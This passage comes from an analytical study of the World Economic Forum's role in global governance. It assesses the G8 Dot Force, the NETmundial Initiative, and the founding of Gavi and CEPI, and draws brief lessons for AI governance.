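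The G8 also faced political pressure that did not come from any of these groups. Hart believes the G8 took up the digital divide mainly to answer protesters who accused it of running the world economy for the rich. Demonstrations had disrupted a WTO meeting in Seattle in late 1999, and the Japanese government wanted to offer developing countries something beyond debt relief. With so many people pressing for action, the G8 would probably have set up a body of this kind even if the WEF had proposed nothing. The WEF therefore does poorly on the test of alternatives.

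### What the Dot Force did, and who paid

The Dot Force first met in Tokyo in November 2000. It had 43 members: 17 from governments, 7 from international organisations, 11 from business and 8 from non-profit organisations. The WEF held one of the business seats and hosted an informal meeting at Davos in January 2001, which the G7 Research Group's *Issue Objectives for the Genoa Summit Meeting 2001* lists as one of five such meetings.

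In May 2001 the DOT Force published *Digital Opportunities for All*, which contained a nine-point plan for the G8's next summit, in Genoa. The plan included several ideas that the leaders had left out of the Okinawa Charter. One of the nine points deals with the least developed countries, and another is a request that development agencies coordinate their work. The members also wanted companies to let skilled staff spend some of their working time training people in developing countries, an idea that loosely resembles the volunteer corps.

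These may not be late successes for the WEF, because the ideas were already common among people who worked on development. Drake had acknowledged in the statement that Kofi Annan had proposed something like the volunteer corps, and had cited American programmes as examples to learn from. The Dot Force had 43 members and a secretariat run by the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, so it could have found these ideas without the WEF's help.

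The G8 leaders endorsed the plan in July 2001. The G7 Research Group's *From Okinawa 2000 to Genoa 2001* gave the Dot Force an overall grade of A because it had presented its report and plan as the leaders had asked. The grade is a fair measure of whether the G8 kept its promise, which was only to study the problem.

Money was much scarcer. In its final report, *Digital Opportunities for All* (2002), the DOT Force counted more than 20 initiatives, some of them still only proposals. France committed $6.5 million to internet access points in Africa. A team working on entrepreneurship asked the G8 governments for $32 million to support small technology businesses, and Hart reports that it received 10 million Canadian dollars (about $6.6 million), all of it from Canada. The resulting organisation, Enablis, also had support from Hewlett-Packard and Accenture (formerly Andersen Consulting), which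 had both belonged to the WEF's task force. The French and Canadian contributions total about $13 million, less than a thousandth of the package Japan had announced on its own.

The Dot Force closed in June 2002, less than two years after its first meeting. Its members looked to the UN ICT Task Force, which Annan had set up in November 2001, to carry on the work. By then the G8 had turned to terrorism and computer network security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The WEF's own initiative was in its "third and final year" by January 2003, according to *Global Digital Divide Initiative Special Meeting for the Business Members*. On the test of persistence, work on the digital divide continued after the Dot Force closed, but it continued at the UN, which had been working on the subject before the WEF's statement arrived.

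### Advice that a government asked for

The WEF does best on uptake, at least at first sight. In paragraph 16 of the charter, the leaders welcomed the work of its Global Digital Divide Initiative and two other groups. In paragraph 18, they told the Dot Force to examine contributions from business and others, and gave the WEF's initiative as the only example. The mandates of official bodies rarely name private ones. But a host that has asked for a report would find it awkward not to mention it, and the instruction to examine contributions did not commit anyone to using them.

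Japan's request also limits how much of the agenda the WEF can have steered. Mori had already suggested information technology as the summit's central theme to the other leaders on a round of visits that spring, and most of them had agreed. The companies were therefore responding on a topic that the Japanese government had chosen. The government could expect them to support a summit about technology, and the backing of big American firms may have been useful, since Kirton noted some reluctance in the US government about a new mechanism. If so, the Japanese government was using the WEF at least as much as the reverse.

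Even so, the invitation gave a hundred companies a formal way to put their views to the chair of the G8, while the governments of most poor countries had only a meeting with some of the leaders on the eve of the summit. The Davos launch in January may have helped the WEF get the invitation, though it is unclear whether Japan made its request before or after the launch. Such access also matters for the WEF's later guidance on AI, because a government that has asked for advice is more likely to read it.

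The WEF probably had some influence on the form of the Dot Force and perhaps on its name, but little on the G8's decision to take up the digital divide. The case for WEF influence would be much stronger if early Japanese drafts of the charter included no taskforce in February but a high-level group with a three-year term in June.

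## Trying to run an institution: the NETmundial Initiative

In 2000 the WEF wrote proposals that the G8 could use or ignore. In 2014 the WEF and two other organisations tried to run a standing body for internet policy, the NETmundial Initiative, which lasted less than two years. The attempt tested the WEF's entrepreneurial power, because the founders had to persuade others to join the body and keep it going.

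### Who governed the internet in 2014

No single organisation governs the internet, but one part of it needs central coordination. If two websites shared an address, computers could not reliably reach the right one. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a not-for-profit company set up in California in 1998, keeps domain names and numerical addresses unique. It has no power over content, but its decisions matter because network operators everywhere rely on the same records. In 2014 ICANN still did this work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which had just announced that it would give up its supervisory role.

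ICANN made decisions on a narrow agenda, and no equivalent body existed for privacy, surveillance and online crime. The UN's main venue for discussing those issues was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an open annual meeting with a very wide agenda that grew out of a UN summit in 2005. The IGF could draw officials' attention to a problem, but it made no decisions and issued no recommendations. Fraundorfer (2017), in *Brazil's Organization of the NETmundial Meeting*, calls it a "hollow mechanism". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, noted that some people liked this about the IGF, since they could talk there without negotiating.

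In the summer of 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the extent of spying by the US National Security Agency, whose targets included Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. The disclosures made American supervision of ICANN harder to defend, even though they were not about domain names. That September Rousseff promised the UN General Assembly that Brazil would propose a "civilian multilateral framework" for the internet. In October, after talks with ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, she announced a global meeting in São Paulo, which turned out to be multistakeholder.

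Chehadé may have contributed to that change, but Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which organised the meeting, is at least as likely a source. Its 21 members already came from government, business, civil society and the technical and academic communities.

### Two days in São Paulo

The NETmundial meeting took place on 23 and 24 April 2014. The usual count is 1,480 participants from 97 countries, though Fraundorfer gives more than 1,200.

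The organisers asked for proposals and received 188, from 46 countries. CGI.br wrote a draft based on them and put it online, where it received 1,370 comments that anyone could read. In the hall, governments, companies, civil society and technical or academic experts queued at four separate microphones, and each speaker had two minutes. After every four speakers, two people taking part from the 33 remote sites had a turn.

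The organisers selected who could attend in person. Civil society groups and companies sent 869 applications, and a committee accepted 500, aiming for a balance of regions, genders and sectors. Government representatives made up 39 per cent of those in the hall.

The final statement was not binding. It covered rights including privacy and free expression, and called for internet governance through "democratic, multistakeholder processes". Participants could not agree to include net neutrality, the rule that networks should treat all traffic equally. Russia, China, India and Cuba criticised the text, and EFF found it disappointing. Even so, the UN Human Rights Council and other bodies later cited it.

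### A second NETmundial

On 28 August 2014 the WEF launched the NETmundial Initiative at its Geneva headquarters. The WEF's briefing paper, *NETmundial Initiative for Internet Governance Cooperation & Development*, called the project the "World Economic Forum NETmundial Initiative" and listed ICANN as a partner. The WEF and ICANN had already worked together on a panel of prominent people, led by the Estonian president Toomas Ilves and Google's Vint Cerf, that reported on internet cooperation in May.

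The World Economic Forum (WEF) argued that it should be involved because it could reach people who never went to internet meetings. In its press release, *New Initiative on Internet Governance (LIVE EVENT)* (2014), it offered its "leader-level" communities and proposed a summit at Davos the following January. Chehadé had a different motive. Governments and companies kept bringing problems to ICANN that had nothing to do with names and numbers. In *How can we safeguard the future of the internet?* (2014), a post on the WEF's website, he wrote that a wider initiative would relieve the "pressure to enlarge our remit and mission".

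Only people invited by the WEF could attend the Geneva meeting, though several hundred people watched a webcast, according to *Event Wrap* (2014) by APNIC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Carolina Rossini, who spoke there for the campaign group Public Knowledge, complained that the day's agenda did not mention human rights.

The founders opened the Initiative to the public on 6 November. Their announcement, *NETmundial Initiative Goes Live, Global Internet Community Invited to Participate* (PR Newswire, 2014), listed CGI.br and ICANN first and the WEF third. They planned a coordination council of 25. *As another group rejects proposal, is NETmundial stillborn?* (Murphy, 2014) reports that the founders would choose 20 members from people who nominated themselves, drawn from four sectors in each of five regions. The other five seats would be permanent,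 with three for the founders, one for the IGF and one for the technical organisations that keep the internet running. Critics soon compared the plan to the UN Security Council.

The budget was small compared with the $1.5 million ICANN had spent on the São Paulo meeting. When the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, asked ICANN what it had spent on the initiative, ICANN referred it to the founders' agreement. Under that agreement, each founder was to pay $201,667, for a total of about $605,000, and lend one employee at least half-time. ICANN told the group that it did not track costs by topic, so it may have spent more.

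### Refusals and concessions

On 16 November, the Internet Society (2014), a membership body for people who build and use the internet, refused to join the council. On 28 November, the International Chamber of Commerce wrote to the founders through BASIS, its internet policy group, opposing the Initiative as it then stood (Weise, 2014). On 4 December, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees technical standards, also declined to join, writing, "No coordination council is needed now" (IAB, 2014).

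The public showed little interest either. The Register's *New 'Internet Security Council' struggling to get off the ground* (2014) reported ten nominations for the council after three weeks. An appeal for policy ideas had produced two or three by early December, one of them about brain–computer interfaces.

The founders made several concessions. They agreed to work from civil society's own nominations, as members of CGI.br's board announced in the *Public Declaration on the NETmundial Initiative* (2014). On 1 December they gave up the permanent seats, according to The Register's *ICANN and co U-turn on permanent seats for 'net 'UN Security Council'* (2014). They also extended the deadline for nominations and had received 46 by mid-December.

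These concessions were limited. In a letter to ICANN's governmental committee, the secretariat of the NETmundial Initiative (2015) said the founders would still have three seats on the first council, for a term of 18 months. It left two more seats open in case the IGF and the technical organisations changed their minds. The council had prominent members, including the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, and China's internet minister, Lu Wei.

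### The founders' reply

The founders always maintained that the Initiative would complement the IGF. People would raise problems at the IGF, and the Initiative would help them find solutions. A government that wanted help with online crime, for example, could consult an online "solutions map" to see who had dealt with it before. CGI.br had a particular reason to want the IGF to survive, since Brazil was to host its 2015 meeting and the UN had to decide that year whether to renew it.

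This division of labour was reasonable on paper, and even some critics thought the IGF was failing. But similar maps and information services were already under way, including one sponsored by the EU. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar the founders had appointed as the Initiative's ambassador, admitted in CircleID (2016) that the clearing house was "probably too ambitious" and that working with those projects would be more efficient.

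Kleinwächter also gave a better reason for having the Initiative. If governments had let the IGF lapse or replaced it with an intergovernmental council, companies, experts and campaigners would still have had somewhere to take part. In December 2015 the UN General Assembly renewed the IGF and took note of the São Paulo meeting, and Kleinwächter thought this removed the urgent need for a fallback.

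### How well the objections hold up

EFF attended the Geneva meeting and objected that the organisers had hand-picked the participants and the proposed steering committee, released the agenda only after it leaked, and spent much of the day in closed bilateral meetings. APNIC's account supports the point about invitations, and the founders' later concessions suggest that they saw a problem too. Kleinwächter admitted that some actions had given an "unhelpful impression" of working from the top down. EFF's objection is well supported, but it applies more to the Initiative of August 2014 than to the one that began work in 2015.

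The Just Net Coalition, a network of campaign groups, made the much larger claim that the Initiative was a corporate-led replacement for UN governance, in a statement summarised in Intellectual Property Watch's *The Caravan Has Set Out For Neo-Liberal Capture Of Global Governance* (2014). Its best evidence was that the WEF had published a similar ambition four years earlier. In the WEF's Global Redesign Initiative, an expert council had recommended a multistakeholder institution for online privacy, copyright and crime, where governments would be "one among many, without always being the final arbiter".

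The behaviour of companies doesn't fit the theory very well. The International Chamber of Commerce, about the closest thing business has to a global lobby, opposed the Initiative. It wrote that many companies could not sign up to the São Paulo principles without legal approval, or take part in the planned crowdfunding. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a research group, was surprised that Google and other big internet firms were missing. The council was designed to give business five of the twenty regional seats, or six of 23 if the WEF's own seat counts as business. A coalition member could answer that capture depends on who writes the agenda, however many seats business has, and the Geneva meeting supports that answer. But if large companies had planned to take over internet governance through the Initiative, more of them would probably have joined it.

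Mueller thought both the founders and their critics were exaggerating. The Initiative could not write a law, withhold an internet address or pay for a network, so it was not governing anything. He saw most of the quarrel as a contest for attention on the world stage. The founders' own rules support his view. The secretariat confirmed that the council would have "no mandate to intervene" in projects on the platform, and governments were free to ignore whatever the projects produced.

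But a lack of authority can't be the whole explanation, because the IGF has no power to decide anything either, and it survived. Mueller's argument works better as a reply to the Just Net Coalition, since the Initiative had very little to capture.

### Why one was accepted and the other was not

The two efforts shared a name, a set of principles and several people, including Chehadé and the São Paulo chair, Virgílio Almeida. Some organisations also judged both, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

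| Organisation | São Paulo meeting | NETmundial Initiative | Main reasons for objecting to the Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Society | Took part and endorsed the outcome | Refused to join the council | Not open or bottom-up; no single platform should coordinate all internet issues |
| IAB | Welcomed it | Refused to join the council, but saw some value in the website | A structured council was premature and might discourage wider participation |
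| International Chamber of Commerce | Applauded it | Opposed it | Formed in closed conversations; the IGF was the right place |
| EFF | Disappointed by the text, but found the process relatively open | Attended the launch and criticised it | Hand-picked participants and a pre-written agenda |

None of the four gave the WEF's corporate funding as its main reason, though EFF called the Initiative "pre-cooked, big business". The link to Davos clearly put off some campaigners, and Julia Pohle, a researcher who followed the dispute, thought it unsettled many in civil society. But it doesn't explain nearly as well why engineers and a business lobby stayed away.

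The São Paulo organisers turned away more than 350 applicants, so selection alone doesn't explain the difference either. Those applicants could still comment on the draft or speak from a remote site, while people who were not invited to Geneva could only watch. Sectors also chose their own representatives on the São Paulo committees.

The other big difference was that São Paulo was a single meeting with a text to finish, while the Initiative looked like a permanent organisation but had no clear task yet. An organisation risks little by endorsing a two-day meeting, but joining a council ties its reputation to that council for years without knowing what the council will do.

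The founders also made things harder by using the name of the São Paulo meeting. EFF and the Just Net Coalition both said that the WEF was free to run its own internet project, but they resented its claim to be the meeting's heir or the main forum. Mueller compared the Initiative unfavourably with the Global Commission on Internet Governance, which was just as exclusive but open about being private. The WEF would probably have met less resistance under its own name, but it would also have attracted less interest.

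The Initiative's problems went beyond its closed procedures, and the concessions of late 2014 did not save it. When its council met in Madrid in February 2016, the founders' support was due to end in June. Lawrence Strickling, the US official in charge of internet policy, said that after two years few people in the community saw a need for the Initiative. "If nobody wants NMI, then why do we persist?" he asked, according to tweets from the meeting collected by Domain Mondo (2016). He also said that some members had wanted to hold that meeting behind closed doors.

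The council's mandate expired on 30 June 2016. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 22 de julho de 2016* (2016), the minutes of a committee meeting three weeks later, records that CGI.br took over the online platform but would not finance projects on it. It also records that ICANN agreed to maintain the solutions map until the end of the year and then close it unless someone else wanted it. The council's final declaration raised the possibility of another NETmundial meeting in 2019 or 2024.

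### Which bodies lasted

CGI.br held NETmundial+10 in São Paulo in April 2024. The meeting produced guidelines on how to run multistakeholder processes, including within multilateral ones. The Internet Governance Project harshly criticised the preparations, complaining that people had to submit an "expression of interest" and wait for approval, that the organisers invited committee members selectively, and that a long public survey had no visible effect on the result. This is one hostile account, but EFF had made similar complaints about the WEF ten years earlier. Corporate funding is not necessary for a closed process, since a public-minded host can run one too.

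ICANN outlived the Initiative. Its contract with the US government ended on 30 September 2016, according to CGI.br's *NOTA PÚBLICA sobre o fim da relação contratual* (2016), and it has managed the internet's names without US supervision since. The IGF has also become more secure. On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished a twenty-year review of its internet summits and adopted the outcome document by consensus, according to the ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that the document made the IGF permanent.

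ICANN survived with a technical function that others depend on, and the IGF survived with a mandate from states. The Initiative had neither, and the WEF's convening power did not make up for their absence.

The Internet Governance Project's article on the 2024 meeting applies a similar test to AI, asking what a global body would govern, how it would make anyone comply, and who would sit on it. It argues that governing AI would take leverage over models, chips, data and applications at once, which no single authority has. This standard is rather demanding, since ICANN has been useful for decades with leverage over one small part of the internet. But the article is a fair warning against expecting to create an AI institution just by inviting the right people to a launch.

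In 2026 ICANN went back to supporting the IGF, the forum that its former chief executive had wanted to complement. CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum* reports that ICANN's board approved a one-time gift of $1 million. That is about five times what ICANN had formally pledged to the NETmundial Initiative.

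## Helping to found institutions: vaccines and epidemics

Two vaccine organisations that went public at Davos had money and a clear task from the start, unlike the NETmundial Initiative, which had prominent backers but little money and no clear task. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched there in January 2000. CEPI, the fund for epidemic vaccines, followed in January 2017. They are probably the best evidence that the WEF can help to found lasting institutions. Enough dated records survive to check how much of each organisation existed before its launch.

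### Gavi before Davos

By the late 1990s, childhood vaccination had stalled or declined in many poor countries, and newer vaccines, such as the one against hepatitis B, hardly reached them. Two UN agencies, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the children's fund UNICEF, were supposed to tackle such problems together through the Children's Vaccine Initiative. But they were rivals, and by 1998 the initiative was close to failure. The fullest account of what happened next is *The Grand Decade for Global Health* (Lidén, 2013). Jon Lidén advised WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, in those years and later interviewed many of the people involved, so his account is well informed, though perhaps a little generous to Brundtland.

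In March 1998 Richard Feachem of the World Bank invited international organisations, foundations, charities and the heads of drug companies to a "Vaccine Summit" in Washington. The main aim was to persuade the companies to invest in new vaccines, especially one against AIDS. Jacques-François Martin, who represented the industry, asked why they should spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an AIDS vaccine when nobody was buying existing vaccines for poor countries. A task force that grew out of the summit largely accepted his point. It recommended wider use of existing vaccines, which would give companies a reason to expect customers for new ones. This reasoning became the central idea behind Gavi, and people were discussing it well before the Davos launch.

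The money came by another route. In late 1998 Bill and Melinda Gates gave $100 million for a children's vaccine programme at PATH, an international health charity. Around the same time, at a dinner at their home in Seattle, they told guests they would give considerably more if they could find an effective way to spend it. Two of the guests, Martin and the new programme's leader, Mark Kane, were also taking part in a task force, led by the Rockefeller Foundation, on getting underused vaccines to the poorest countries. They told the Gateses about its plan for an alliance outside the UN's control, which appealed to them because they did not want to pay for existing UN programmes.

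In March 1999, 34 people met at the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre in Bellagio, Italy, to discuss the plan. The foundation regards this meeting as the creation of Gavi and says the participants set up a provisional board, for which the foundation immediately made $500,000 available. According to Lidén, the participants discussed a global vaccine alliance but left its structure and financing open until a provisional board met in July. The two accounts differ by only four months, and in both the founders had agreed on the basic plan by the summer of 1999.

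The July meeting settled the alliance's objectives, governance and management. The working group asked the Gates family for up to $750 million in an application of no more than five pages. Brundtland chaired the first formal board meeting in October, and on 23 November Bill Gates signed the grant agreement, which guaranteed $750 million over five years.

### What the launch added

Gavi therefore already had a board, a chair and $750 million when it launched at Davos in January 2000. The WEF provided a public platform for the launch. Gavi's own history, *How an Audacious Idea Led to a Healthier Generation*, lists the heads of WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank, President Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, and the head of the drug company Merck among those present. *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance* (Gómez and Atun, 2013) reports that Kofi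 Annan made the official announcement. Gavi received more press attention than any single health initiative before it, but Lidén attributes this to the size of the gift.

Publicity of this kind can bring in money. By the end of 2000, pledges from Norway, Britain and the Netherlands had raised Gavi's resources well above $1 billion. The Davos launch may have helped, but Brundtland was a former prime minister of Norway and had little need of it to get a hearing from the Norwegian government.

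Gavi's design was still incomplete when it launched in January 2000. In Lidén's words, it "did not look innovative as much as simply unfinished". Its staff and partners spent the next six months arguing about how to use the money. Tore Godal, who ran the secretariat, persuaded them to invite applications from all 77 countries that the World Bank classed as low-income, without a pilot phase. John Lloyd, a young WHO expert, proposed paying governments $20 for each child vaccinated and letting them decide how to spend it. These ideas came from health officials after the Davos meeting and became some of Gavi's best-known features.

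A similar partnership started without Davos. Brundtland launched the Medicines for Malaria Venture, which develops malaria drugs, at a ceremony in Geneva in November 1999. The comparison is not exact because the venture began with only $4 million, though the Gates Foundation soon added $25 million.

Organisations tend to date Gavi's founding to the meeting they hosted. In Gavi's history, Schwab calls Gavi "one of the first major platform initiatives of the World Economic Forum". *Multilateral paralysis is harming global health* (2026), an article by Gavi's chief executive for the World Economic Forum (WEF) website, describes Gavi as "founded at the World Economic Forum". By contrast, *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2025), a book chapter, gives a detailed account of Gavi's founding without mentioning Davos. The dates support the chapter, since the WEF came after the World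 Bank, the Gates family and the Rockefeller Foundation.

The WEF has no seat of its own on Gavi's board, where drug companies have two. Davos is still useful to Gavi for meeting companies, and in 2016 Gavi launched a scheme there to find new technology for delivering vaccines. But companies have never supplied much of Gavi's funding. Private donors other than the Gates Foundation supply about 2 per cent of its resources. When donors pledged more than $9 billion at a summit in June 2025, the private sector made about $149 million in new commitments, according to Aidspan, a group that monitors health funding.

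### CEPI after Ebola

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between 2013 and 2016. Researchers had about 15 possible vaccines in early development in 2014, but none was licensed, and field trials took a year to begin. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* (Bernasconi, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by CEPI employees, explains why companies had not done more. A new vaccine typically costs between $500 million and $1 billion over ten years. Nobody knows when or where a disease like Ebola will break out next, and the people most likely to need a vaccine can't pay much for it.

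Four expert panels examined the response to the epidemic, including one at WHO and one appointed by the UN secretary-general. They lamented that no vaccine had been ready, and that Merck and GSK had shelved two promising ones as the epidemic ended. *Vaccines as Epidemic Insurance* describes their reports as the immediate stimulus for CEPI. The idea of a fund for such vaccines was older. In *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*, Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023) note that histories disagree about when the idea began but agree that it gained real momentum at a meeting WHO hosted in Oslo in October 2015.

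Three months later, in January 2016, people discussed the plan at Davos, where the early ideas "were consolidated", according to Bernasconi and colleagues. This could mean that the future funders agreed on a design, or only that people who already agreed with one another met again. The privacy of Davos makes it hard to tell which. Halabi and colleagues read summaries of CEPI board meetings held from August 2016 on, so CEPI had a board by then. The public launch at Davos in January 2017 therefore presented an organisation that already existed, much as the Gavi launch had.

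The WEF was also a formal founder of CEPI, McNeill's example of entrepreneurial power. The other founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. The WEF had no comparable position in Gavi.

However, other organisations paid for CEPI. At the launch, Gates announced that his foundation, the Wellcome Trust, Norway and Germany would provide several hundred million dollars. *The 2017 Oslo conference report on neglected tropical diseases* gives CEPI's initial funding as about $630 million. The table below shows CEPI's investors as of November 2019, as listed by Bernasconi and colleagues.

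| Investor | Millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| Norway | 191.8 |
| Japan | 125.0 |
| Germany | 102.4 |
| Wellcome Trust | 100.4 |
| Gates Foundation | 100.0 |
| European Commission | 89.6 |
| United Kingdom | 12.6 |
| Canada | 10.7 |
| Australia | 4.9 |
| Belgium | 0.6 |

These sums total $738 million, 73 per cent of it from governments and the European Commission. The list does not include the WEF, India or any drug company. CEPI also took its first priorities, Lassa fever, Nipah and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), from a WHO list.

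The WEF did more for CEPI than for Gavi. It joined CEPI as a founder and hosted talks a year before the launch, when some of the plan was probably still undecided. But Davos came after the expert panels and the Oslo meeting, so the WEF did not originate the idea. CEPI would probably exist even without the WEF, because the Gates Foundation and Norway had both been funding Gavi since 2000 and did not need a host to introduce them. The WEF may have been more useful in bringing in the heads of drug companies, whose factories and staff CEPI would need. Without it, CEPI might have started later or with less help from industry. Minutes showing that a company or government first committed itself at Davos in 2016 would considerably strengthen the case that the WEF influenced CEPI's founding.

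### Children vaccinated and deaths averted

Both organisations easily pass the tests of uptake and persistence, and Gavi has had a large effect on public health. Its chief executive says that more than 1.2 billion children have been vaccinated with its support. *Participation pathways in global vaccine partnerships and their implications for immunization systems*, an article from May 2026, gives slightly older totals of more than 1.1 billion children and 18.8 million future deaths averted. Gavi has used the same figures in its own publicity. The figure for deaths averted comes from models of what would have happened without the vaccines. Some of the children would have been vaccinated without Gavi.

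Comparisons of vaccination rates are better evidence of what Gavi itself changed. In one such comparison, Jaupart and colleagues found that from Gavi's founding until 2016, its support increased coverage with the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine by 12 per cent (uncertainty range 6.6 to 17.5 per cent) and with measles vaccines by 8.8 per cent. *The role of global health partnerships in vaccine equity* (Nunes, McKee and Howard, 2024), a review of 68 articles, cites these results and Gandhi's finding that Gavi had mixed success in reducing inequality between countries.

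Gavi also got lower prices, though more slowly than its founders had hoped. It expected that buying for dozens of countries at once would be enough to bring prices down, but for the first ten years the effect was disappointing. It then began guaranteeing manufacturers a certain volume of sales. In 2013 an Indian company agreed to sell a vaccine against five diseases for $1.19 a dose, compared with an average of $2.17 the year before.

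Donors pledged $7.5 billion to Gavi in January 2015 and $8.8 billion in June 2020, according to two editions of the news column *Public health round-up*. Governments provide about 80 per cent of Gavi's money. The Gates Foundation had committed $4.1 billion by June 2022.

### COVID-19 and the failure to share

CEPI had been working for three years when COVID-19 appeared. In one project, it worked with the University of Oxford and the company Janssen on vaccines against Lassa fever, Nipah and MERS. MERS is caused by a coronavirus, and the Oxford researchers used the same basic method for the COVID-19 vaccine they developed with AstraZeneca. According to Halabi and colleagues, CEPI's most visible success was helping to make that vaccine available worldwide. They report that the vaccine saved 6 million lives in its first year, counting all doses and not only those attributable to CEPI.

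Their study draws on 28 CEPI contracts and interviews with nine key CEPI personnel, as part of an external review. This gave them access to documents that other researchers had not seen. But they did not interview the companies or the other international organisations, which they acknowledge as a weakness.

CEPI, Gavi, WHO and UNICEF also set up COVAX, a scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines and sharing them among countries. Rich governments were to buy through COVAX with their own money, and poorer countries would receive subsidised doses. In principle, everyone could gain, because nobody knew in mid-2020 which vaccines would work, and a government that joined would have a share in CEPI's many candidates instead of relying on one or two.

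Most rich governments secured vaccines by signing contracts directly with manufacturers. By March 2021 the United States alone had bought more than 1 billion doses, all for its own population. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but had shipped only about 1.1 billion by mid-January 2022, and 1.72 billion by that September. Nearly 85 per cent of the doses administered worldwide went to people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

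COVAX still did a good deal for the poorest countries. It eventually provided nearly 2 billion doses and supplied 74 per cent of the COVID-19 vaccines that low-income countries received, the journal Science reported. But it broke its promise that they would get vaccines at the same time as rich countries.

CEPI's contracts included terms on fair access, but it got the best terms from universities and small biotechnology companies, because the largest manufacturers needed its money less. Although CEPI was well funded and competently run, it also had no authority to make governments share vaccines when they wanted to put their own citizens first.

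### Single diseases and whole health systems

Critics had been warning about the limits of such partnerships since Gavi's early years. *Global health priorities* (Ollila, 2005) argued that these partnerships concentrated on a few infectious diseases and technical products while neglecting clinics, staff and other parts of the health system. The diseases at the top of the international agenda caused most illness in sub-Saharan Africa but less than a third of it worldwide. New vaccines were also expensive, so countries that introduced them with Gavi's help might struggle to pay for them later. Children whom health services did not reach with the old vaccines would not get the new ones either.

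Ollila's most important point for the study of agendas is that partnerships with companies can draw attention away from problems that a product can't solve. Tobacco, alcohol and unhealthy food cause a great deal of disease, and governments can reduce it by restricting how companies sell and advertise these goods. A partnership in which companies help make the decisions is unlikely to propose many restrictions on companies, even if it does valuable work on vaccines.

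The drug industry set conditions for its participation in Gavi. Nunes and colleagues describe how Jean Stéphenne, a former president of the vaccine maker SmithKline Biologicals, presented them at a partners' meeting in the Netherlands in 2000. The conditions included respect for intellectual property and a ban on compulsory licensing, in which a government lets other manufacturers make a patented product without the owner's permission. Gavi has since limited the companies' influence on individual decisions. In 2011 its board asked their representatives to leave the room while it discussed paying for new kinds of vaccine. They can now stay and answer questions but can't vote on decisions that affect their income, and the same rule applies to any other member that stands to receive money. These limits deal reasonably well with conflicts of interest over particular purchases, but do much less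 about the original choice to treat poor health as a problem that cheaper vaccines could solve.

Evidence from individual countries is mixed. *Evaluating Global Health Partnerships* (Kamya, Shearer and colleagues, 2016) examined Uganda's application to Gavi for the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. The people involved mostly considered the process effective and legitimate, but did not think working as a partnership had made it more efficient. The Ministry of Education took no part, although the vaccine was for adolescent girls. The study is small, with seven interviews and 11 surveys, and covers only one application.

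Gavi's defenders reply that its work also helps health systems. Seth Berkley, a former chief executive, points out in a collection of interviews from Gavi that "vaccines don't deliver themselves". They need clinics, reliable data and refrigerated transport, which Gavi has helped to pay for. Lidén adds that in the 1990s donors had spent money on buildings and training while pharmacy shelves stayed empty, with little effect on people's health.

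Gavi now accepts part of the criticism. Gavi (2025) acknowledged that international health investments had created many agencies with "increasingly overlapping mandates", which made things harder for the countries they were meant to help. *The Gavi Leap* (2025), a comment in the medical journal The Lancet by Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, called for transformative change in the global health system. In January 2026 she went further and proposed that global health institutions merge their operations within countries (Gavi, 2026).

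The critics were right about fragmentation, but health systems might not have received the money even if Gavi had not existed, because the Gates family had already turned down a request to support WHO's own vaccine work. The WEF deserves little of the blame, since the donors and the drug industry already preferred products with measurable results before they went to Davos.

### Paying for a disaster that has not happened

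CEPI is a rare example of governments and charities spending large sums to prepare for a catastrophe. Its staff cite an estimate that a disease as contagious and deadly as the 1918 influenza could kill nearly 33 million people in six months. CEPI funds vaccines for known diseases, as well as methods that would let researchers quickly make a vaccine against "Disease X", WHO's name for a germ that nobody has identified yet.

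Even so, people had discussed the idea for years, and the founders acted only after a smaller disaster, Ebola, had killed thousands of people and caused about $53 billion in economic and social costs. CEPI's funding was also modest compared with the need. *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* puts the minimum cost of taking vaccines against epidemic diseases through early human trials at $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion. The $738 million that CEPI had from its listed investors in late 2019 would have covered at most about a quarter of that.

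The remedy suited nearly everyone involved. Drug companies received grants to work on vaccines they could not otherwise have afforded to develop. CEPI, for example, offered the American company Inovio $56 million for vaccines against Lassa fever and MERS. Governments bought some protection for their own citizens, and the charities were pursuing their missions. A few rich donors covered most of the cost, and no company had to give up a profitable business. Cooperation broke down over COVAX, when sharing vaccines would have required rich governments to let some of their own people wait longer.

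Some measures against catastrophic AI risk resemble CEPI's work. AI companies could gain from better methods for testing their models or protecting them from theft, and a forum they finance might well help start an organisation to develop these methods. Limits on building or releasing powerful models would be a much harder subject for such a forum, because they would burden its own members. Unlike the drug companies that worked with CEPI, which were not making the viruses, AI companies build the systems that might cause the harm.

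## Providing a stage: digital trade rules in 2019 and AI executives in 2026

Gavi and CEPI already existed when their founders presented them at Davos. Governments similarly use the meeting to announce policies, and company heads use it to state their views publicly. The WEF supplies the audience, but that alone doesn't give it a say in what they announce.

### Why ministers meet on the margins

Davos is a convenient place for side meetings because many ministers are already there. On 25 January 2019, trade ministers held at least two such meetings there. Guy Parmelin, a member of the Swiss government, chaired a discussion of WTO reform with the WTO's director-general and representatives of 32 members, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research's *Trade ministers in Davos address challenges faced by WTO* (2019). Australia, Japan and Singapore hosted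 the other meeting, a breakfast about electronic commerce.

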